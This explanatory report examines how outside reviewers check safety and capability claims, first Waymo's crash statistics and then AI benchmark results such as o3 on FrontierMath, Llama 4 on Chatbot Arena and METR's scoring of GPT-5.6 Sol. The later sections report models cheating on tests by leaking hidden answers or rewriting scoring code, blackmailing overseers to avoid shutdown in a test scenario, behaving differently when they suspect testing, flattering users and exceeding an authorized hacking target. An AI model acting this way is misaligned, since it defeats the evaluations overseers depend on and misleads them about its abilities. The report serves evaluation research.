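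Tesla also cited its crash figures in its application for approval across the European Union, claiming 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres in Europe (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*).

### What Waymo publishes

On 24 September 2026 Waymo reported that its taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo also announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It calculated that there had been 841 fewer injury crashes and assumed that each would have injured at least one person.

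Waymo lets outsiders recompute its results. It publishes files with its miles in each city, a list of its crashes with the ID numbers of its reports to NHTSA, the human benchmark for each type of outcome, and the distribution of its driving across small map squares. Waymo (2025) also publishes release notes that describe changes in method and link to past versions of the data, so outsiders can track changes without using the Internet Archive.

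The human benchmarks come from a 2024 paper by John Scanlon and colleagues, who combined state records of police-reported crashes with estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, applied the method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

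The most detailed figures on Waymo's website cover the 220.6 million miles to March 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

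These rates imply that human drivers would have had about 864 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 157.

### What each adjustment does to Waymo's result

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes when it calculates the human crash rate. This favours Waymo, but it is correct, because counting crashes would make human drivers look too good. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo records the miles of only one of the cars in such a collision, so it needs the rate per driver. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles.

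Waymo also leaves minor crashes out of its headline comparison because human drivers' minor crashes are poorly recorded. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The measured difference between Waymo and human drivers still depends heavily on which outcome is compared. The earlier *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo includes comparisons for the broader outcomes in its download files.

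Waymo doesn't count crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if its driving may have contributed, or crashes in which its car was legally parked. Both exclusions lower its crash rate. Waymo says it leaves these crashes out because the police records behind the benchmark also omit vehicles that made no contact and treat parked cars as fixed objects.

Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for crashes that the police never hear of. It assumes that 32% go unreported, which makes the true number 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the police count. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be 73% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate without a margin of error, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. But the correction cannot be the main source of the result, because Waymo's advantage is also 82% on the airbag benchmark, which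 has no such correction.

Waymo's adjustments for location also raise the benchmark. The company leaves out freeways, where people crash less, because it has driven few miles on them. It then weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there, because people crash more in dense districts, where a ride-hailing service does much of its driving. Without this step, the comparison would include Waymo's downtown driving and human driving in quiet suburbs.

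San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but an estimated 56% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had, so a sceptic should check that city's benchmark most closely. The table shows how Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would change if the benchmark were lower.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.91 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.66 | 73% |
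| Phoenix benchmark for every city | 2.03 | 65% |
| Phoenix benchmark, no correction for unreported crashes | 1.38 | 49% |

Phoenix has the lowest benchmark of the five cities, and it is unrealistically low for San Francisco. Even against that benchmark, Waymo's cars would have had about half as many injury crashes as human drivers. The Phoenix benchmark already includes Waymo's location weighting, which a sceptic could remove using the downloadable files.

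Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for time of day, because the available data on human mileage are yearly averages. People crash more late at night, so if Waymo's taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The taxis also sometimes drive empty, which lowers their injury rate because there are fewer people on board to injure. But Waymo's advantage is at least as large when measured by crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

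The benchmark also covers every driver on the road, including drunk ones. Waymo defends including them because it wants to know how its service changes the roads as they are. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber may care more about how Waymo compares with a sober professional. Waymo argues that public data on such drivers are too limited for a full comparison. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used Uber's crash and mileage reports in San Francisco as a benchmark. But Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state, too few for firm conclusions about injuries.

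### Checks from outside the companies

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day per violation. The rule makes it risky to hide a serious crash, but the reports alone don't give a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report their mileage, and that those whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes simply because they learn of more. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the description of the crash.

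NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The agency explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. The Verge expected the changes to matter most to Tesla.

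Operators of driverless cars used to report every crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), Waymo no longer has to report a crash in which another car bumps a taxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and leaves someone with a sore neck but no trip to hospital. Rear-end collisions are the largest group of Waymo's injury crashes, 73 against a benchmark of 139. Its headline injury rate could therefore fall a little for reasons unrelated to driving, unless it keeps reporting such crashes voluntarily. The airbag and serious-injury figures would not change, because companies must still report those crashes.

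Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared damage and injury claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same areas. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent car models that have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Unlike Waymo's crash counts, claims also reflect who was to blame.

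Critics point out that Waymo's own staff wrote much of this research. The study covering 7.1 million miles lists Waymo email addresses for its authors, and three of them were among the six who wrote Swiss Re's first study, which covered 3.8 million miles. Hawkins reported in The Verge that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that it publishes in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can reproduce its results from public data. The public data are the stronger reply, because peer reviewers normally judge the methods without inspecting the company's logs.

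For Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a journalist read through eight months of Waymo's individual crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. If driverless cars prevent intersection crashes especially well, as Waymo's figures suggest, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain, and the paper's results suggest they do. This method cannot show how often the cars crash, but the results give some support to Waymo's account of which crashes they avoid.

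The mileage is harder to verify because Waymo supplies it and NHTSA does not ask for it. California requires driverless companies to report their miles, which gives outsiders a partial check. Waymo's injury rate would match the human benchmark only if the company had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo's record on serious injuries is already informative, even though the count is small. Its figures to March 2026 imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. By chance, a count of three could come from a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 82% below the human benchmark.

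Deaths are much rarer than crashes. The United States had about 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, a fleet would have about 3.6 deaths in 270 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than the national one, a fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles with no deaths, 354 million with one, or 470 million with two. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for Waymo, because it includes rural highways, where cars travel much faster than on city streets.

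Waymo counts deaths within "serious injury or worse" and does not report them separately because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has already published the benchmark for fatal crashes that it plans to use once it has the miles, which leaves it less room to pick a convenient one later. In the meantime it cites its own simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, which is much weaker evidence than miles on the road. In the simulation, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

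The serious-injury figures make a lower death rate likely but don't prove it, because a rare fault could kill people without causing many lesser injuries. Waymo also pools results from all its software versions, so a fault in the newest one could go unnoticed for millions of miles. The comparison so far covers only surface streets, not freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

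## o3 and Llama 4: scores the released models did not match

Anyone with access to an AI model can repeat a test on it, whereas outsiders cannot make Waymo's taxis drive the same miles again. In April 2025 outsiders tested the newly released models o3, from OpenAI, and Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, and got much worse results than the developers had announced. In each case the announced score came from a different version from the one released to the public. These tests measured ability, but the same problem can occur in tests of dangerous skills.

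### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One of its headline results came from FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a computer can check the answer. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that o3 had scored a little over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. The public could not yet use o3, so outsiders could not rerun the test.

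OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, published its own result for the released model, which was closer to 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computing for each problem, or used different problems, since its test covered an early set of 180 and Epoch's covered 290.

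The last reason is very unlikely to be the full explanation. A score of 25% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. Suppose the larger set kept all the old problems except ten that Epoch had made public, o3 had solved all ten of those, and it could solve none of the new problems. It would still have solved 35 of 290, or 12%. That is close to Epoch's figure, but only because every assumption is as unfavourable to o3 as possible.

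There is better evidence that the model itself had changed. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, had scored the December version at OpenAI's invitation and tested the released one in April. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the two were different models. The December version had access to more computing than OpenAI offers customers. OpenAI had also trained it on 75% of the puzzle dataset, and had tuned the released version for chat and other products. On the same set of puzzles, the December version scored 76%, or 88% with the limits on computing lifted. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium.

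When ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back early were more often correct, which suggested that the missing puzzles were harder and that 82% was too high. Counting every missing answer as a failure would have given about 30%.

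Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said during the December presentation that the FrontierMath score came from "aggressive" computing settings. TechCrunch pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's. The 25% may be accurate for one version running with a great deal of computing, but most people who heard that "o3" had solved a quarter of the problems would have expected the released o3 to do the same. Without the records of OpenAI's runs, outsiders can't work out how much of the difference came from the model, the computing or the harness.

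### Who paid for the test, and who could see the answers

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it named OpenAI only on the day of the o3 presentation. In January 2025 a contributor to a web forum complained, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements to stop the problems from leaking, but did not know that an AI developer would receive them.

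Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, but it could have told the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying. Epoch admitted that it had not done so consistently.

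Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but acknowledged that Epoch had not verified it. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

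A promise not to train on the problems also does not stop a developer from using them to choose between trial versions of a model, as several people pointed out in the forum discussion. A developer that can run the test whenever it likes can keep a version that did well on that particular test, without the answers ever entering the training data.

A reviewer can use a holdout set to look for both issues. If a developer has trained on the answers it can see, or picked versions by their scores on those questions, its model should do worse on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two sets of scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a smaller set of harder questions that Epoch added in 2025.

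| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. This is only mild evidence against cheating because the sets are small. In Tiers 1 to 3, a gap would have needed to be about 15 points to be significant, so a modest unfair advantage could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also can't show whether the December 2024 o3 score was fair, since it concerns a different model.

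FrontierMath had a more basic fault, which affected every developer's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Both the 25% and the 10% therefore probably understated what o3 could do, and rerunning the test with the same answer key would have repeated the mistake. Reviewers can also use the errors to check whether a model was exposed to the answers beforehand. A model that solves a problem correctly should not match a faulty answer, so a model that often gave the faulty answers had probably been exposed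 to them.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its headline result was second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one used in chess. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, A should win a share of their contests equal to

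1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of contests, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52%.

Users who downloaded Maverick found it worse than models that ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may have been because Meta had entered a slightly different version in the Arena, "optimized for conversationality". Meta had called it an experimental chat version in its announcement, but readers could easily miss that. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please voters. When they added the public version, it ranked 32nd.

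Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) added a second complaint. It argued that a company could enter many variants in the Arena and publish only the best score, because companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release. Singh and colleagues had collected a sample of the Arena's contests from January to March 2025 and identified the unnamed models in it. In the month before the Llama 4 release, Meta was testing 27 private variants, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten, and the team found none from any university laboratory.

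Most of the authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose own models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, rejected much of the paper. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It also argued that testing many variants helps developers find their best model, which is part of a benchmark's purpose. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with LMArena's first public response because it did not address vendors picking the highest score and withdrawing the rest.

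### What the best of 27 gains from luck

The two sides were partly arguing about different effects. A variant can rank first because it is better or because its voters happened to rate it generously, and each effect requires a different calculation.

If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, their measured scores would still have differed, because each score rests on a limited number of votes. Chance variation usually follows a bell curve, and the highest of 27 scores drawn from one is on average about 2.0 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. A company that published only its highest score would therefore overstate its model by about that much on average. The best of two scores averages about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 50 about 2.25, so most of the inflation comes from the first few tries.

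How many points this adds depends on the number of votes. If a model always faces evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of its Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Votes for each variant | Standard deviation | Expected gain, best of 2 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 6 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 4 points | 16 points | 17 points |
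| 3,000 | 6 points | 4 points | 13 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organizers, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have moved up the leaderboard by luck.

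The paper's claims of larger gains are weaker. Its main text reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain resulted from a spread the researchers had chosen. LMArena's own simulation, for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, gave a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table.

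LMArena also argued that the lucky gain fades as new votes arrive. It does, but slowly. Under LMArena's old rule, a pre-tested model went on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so the lucky votes stayed in its score. The best of 27 equally good variants would have started about 16 points too high. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score "provisional" until another 2,000 votes had come in. By then half the votes would be new, and the score would still be about 8 points too high. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the lucky gain.

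The calculation is different when some variants really are better than others. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and voting noise adds a standard deviation of 8. The combined standard deviation is about 17, so the best measured variant should score about 34 points above the average. Roughly 27 of those points are real and 7 are luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that argues the Arena's side, makes the same distinction and treats only the luck as bias. Singh and colleagues found a larger gap when they entered two different variants of another Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

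Luck cannot explain the Maverick result. In the Cohere tests, a 38-point difference covered about ten places on the leaderboard, so a fall of 30 places suggests a gap of more than 100 points. That is several times what picking the best of 27 variants would gain by chance. Meta's entry was probably much better at winning votes than the released model. By September 2025, LMArena had a policy of listing only generally available models, which addresses this problem.

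The same arithmetic makes a dangerous model look safe when the developer wants a low score. In the invented example with a 20% threshold, suppose the developer tests 27 equally capable snapshots of a model, each of which would complete 24% of tasks in the long run. With 200 independent runs per snapshot, the standard deviation of each score is about 3 percentage points. The lowest of the 27 scores would be about 18%, which the developer could publish as evidence that the model was below the threshold. A reviewer who retested that snapshot would probably get a result near 24%, because the 18% was low by chance.

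### Establishing which version a reviewer has tested

A replication checks a developer's figure only if both sides tested the same model in the same way, and a name such as "o3" is not enough to show that they did. Developers usually give each snapshot a dated name, which a reviewer should record along with the reasoning effort setting, the harness and the version of the test. For example, Epoch numbers the versions of its FrontierMath software. In November 2025 it issued a new version that let models process up to ten times as much text, and it reran several leading models.

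When anyone can download a model's weights, a reviewer can compute their hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. If the developer published the hash of the weights it tested, a match shows that the downloaded and tested files are identical, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the developer's label.

Most leading models run only on a company's own servers, so reviewers can see their answers but not their weights. Reviewers can still send the same prompts many times and compare the pattern of answers with a reference sample. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the weights Meta had published. Epoch used a rougher version of the method when it tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through another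 company's servers, first checking that the model scored equally well there on public tests.

Comparing answers can't show which snapshot a developer tested months earlier if outsiders never had access to that snapshot. ARC Prize could make its comparison because it had tested both versions of o3 itself, and it still relied on OpenAI to confirm what had changed. A reviewer who hasn't tested both versions needs the developer's logs, which record the exact snapshot used in each run. A developer could make later disputes easier to settle, without revealing anything about the model, by publishing a hash of the weights at the time of the test.

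### When a rival runs the safety tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran their own internal tests for unsafe behaviour on each other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters that would otherwise have blocked the test prompts, and they published their findings in August. This exposed the models to tests that their own developers had not designed, but it was not a replication, because neither company reran the tests behind the other's safety claims.

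Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they agreed with or flattered users when they should not have. In an artificial scenario with strong incentives, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge of them to avoid being shut down.

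OpenAI reported that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure. The OpenAI models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Which approach is safer depends on the use, and a company could make either look better by reporting only errors or only refusals.

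A competitor already has tests, computing and skilled staff that few other reviewers can match, and it does not depend on the developer for income. It also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, so Anthropic's praise of o3 is more convincing than the same praise would be from a consultant OpenAI had hired.

The same incentive makes a rival's criticism less reliable. A company can choose tests on which its own models do well, or know better how to get good behaviour from them. Reciprocal testing can also tempt both sides to be lenient, since each expects to be tested in return. Companies also don't like giving rivals close access to their products. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken terms of service that bar using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute had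 nothing to do with the safety tests. Publishing the prompts and transcripts would let others check a rival's findings, but it would also let developers train on the tests.

### Systems that behave differently under test

All these checks assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which was not true of the diesel cars Volkswagen sold from about 2009 to 2015. Their software recognized the official emissions test from signs such as wheels that turned while the steering wheel stayed still. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal US limit of nitrogen oxides.

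A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test on the right car with the right software, and the car would have passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults, but in September 2015 it admitted to using the software, which it had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide.

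AI models can also react to signs that they are being tested, without being programmed to. Safety tests often have unnatural features, such as a company with a generic name or an unattended password that would help the model misbehave. Some models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and some of them then behave better, so a good result may show how the model acts when it believes it is being watched. But a model that takes a scenario for fiction may also do something it would refuse to do for a real customer. A result is therefore harder to interpret when the model has noticed the test, because it could make the model look either safer or less safe than it is.

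Records of what a model does for real users would show how it behaves outside tests, but developers hold those records, and privacy limits what they can share. Outsiders can instead build tests from realistic material, or give the model the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare its behaviour. Some researchers have also tried altering a model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test, which requires access to the weights. These methods can reveal a difference in behaviour, but if they find none, the model may still have picked up on a sign that the researchers overlooked.

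## GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one set of runs

The announced scores for o3 and Llama 4 came from versions the public never got, but results can also vary for a single model. In June 2026 the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

### How METR measures a time horizon

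METR's main measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

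The test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times as the length of the task. For the others it mostly relies on expert estimates. The model typically attempts each task six times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the passes and fails:

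p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is half. *β* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and *β* are the ones that make the observed passes and fails most likely.

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, METR's published figures imply that *h* is about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model a 91% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. Because the curve is so flat, a modest change in the success rate on long tasks changes the horizon a lot.

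METR has few long tasks for fitting the curve. When METR (2026) announced the current version of the test, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

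### Three ways to count cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by earlier models, some of which rewrote the scoring code. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before anyone changes a score.

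METR's standing rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. For Sol it also calculated the two alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The intervals reflect chance, mainly in which tasks the test includes, but not the choice of rule, which changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

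Under the formula, if Sol's curve were as flat as Opus 4.6's, a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean a 45% chance of completing a 16-hour task, 71 hours would mean 71%, and 270 hours would mean 84%. These percentages are only illustrative, because METR fits the slope afresh each time. Scoring a few dozen runs on the longest tasks differently could account for most of the gap between the three horizons.

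Leaving out the cheating runs is not a neutral choice, because it removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate. Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of four long tasks. On two of them it works honestly and passes five of the six attempts at each, and on the other two it cheats every time. If cheating counts as failure, it passes 10 of 24 runs, or 42%. If cheating counts as success, it passes 22 of 24, or 92%. If the cheating runs are left out, it passes 10 of 12, or 83%, and the result covers only two of the four tasks. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the model would have done just as well on the other two tasks without cheating, which is generous if models cheat most where honest work is failing.

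The crashed runs in the invented 20% threshold example were different, because a harness that crashes at random removes easy and hard tasks alike.

Counting cheating as failure has the opposite bias. Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours probably underestimates what it can do, unless METR missed a good deal of cheating. But the rule does keep Sol's result comparable with those of earlier models that METR scored the same way.

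OpenAI would gain from citing 11.3 hours in a safety report, since that is below the 16 hours or more that METR had estimated for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and from citing 270 hours in sales material. Campaigners for stricter regulation could also use 270 hours, while a rival selling its own coding model would rather quote 11.3. METR had an interest too, because its graph of time horizons is its best-known work, and a point at 11.3 hours would have looked ordinary there and prompted few questions.

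### What METR concluded, and whether the evidence supports it

METR published all three figures but wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it inferred that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post.

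METR had a better-supported result for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, fitted the trend.

The trend in time horizons is some help in judging Sol's three results. In a January note, METR (2026) put the growth at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. A model on that path from Opus 4.6 would have reached roughly 25 hours by June, which is inside the intervals for both 11.3 and 71 hours. To reach 270 hours, Sol would have needed more than a year's progress at that rate in four months. But the trend alone cannot rule out such a jump, because reviewers test a new model partly to find out whether it has broken from the trend.

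The benchmark scores are better evidence, and outsiders can now look at some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September at the launch of Sol's successor, compares Sol's results with those of rival models. Sol scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on five of the six coding tests and beat it by less than three points on the sixth. This fits METR's view that Sol was not far ahead of other models. However, OpenAI chose the tests, and by then a low score for Sol made the new model look better.

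METR's conclusion about automated research was therefore probably right, although the company under review supplied much of the support for it. The conclusion also covered only part of the risk. METR tested mainly for capability because it thought a lack of capability was what currently limits the chance of a catastrophic loss of control. It found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported misbehaviour that a more deceptive model would have hidden. METR said it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that nobody could determine whether they had without deep access to the company's internal systems.

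Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed to a finding that complicates this reassurance. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that Sol remarked on being tested far less often than its predecessor. Sol may have noticed less often, or it may have noticed without saying so. Later results also showed that overt misbehaviour can be serious in itself. OpenAI built a hacking test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time.

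### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

METR got its three figures by applying three scoring rules to one set of runs. Results can differ just as widely between harnesses under a single scoring rule. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

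ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories into summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort.

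| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest setting than it did at the highest setting without it. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. (Both sums exceed the $10,000 limit per run in the written testing policy of ARC Prize.)

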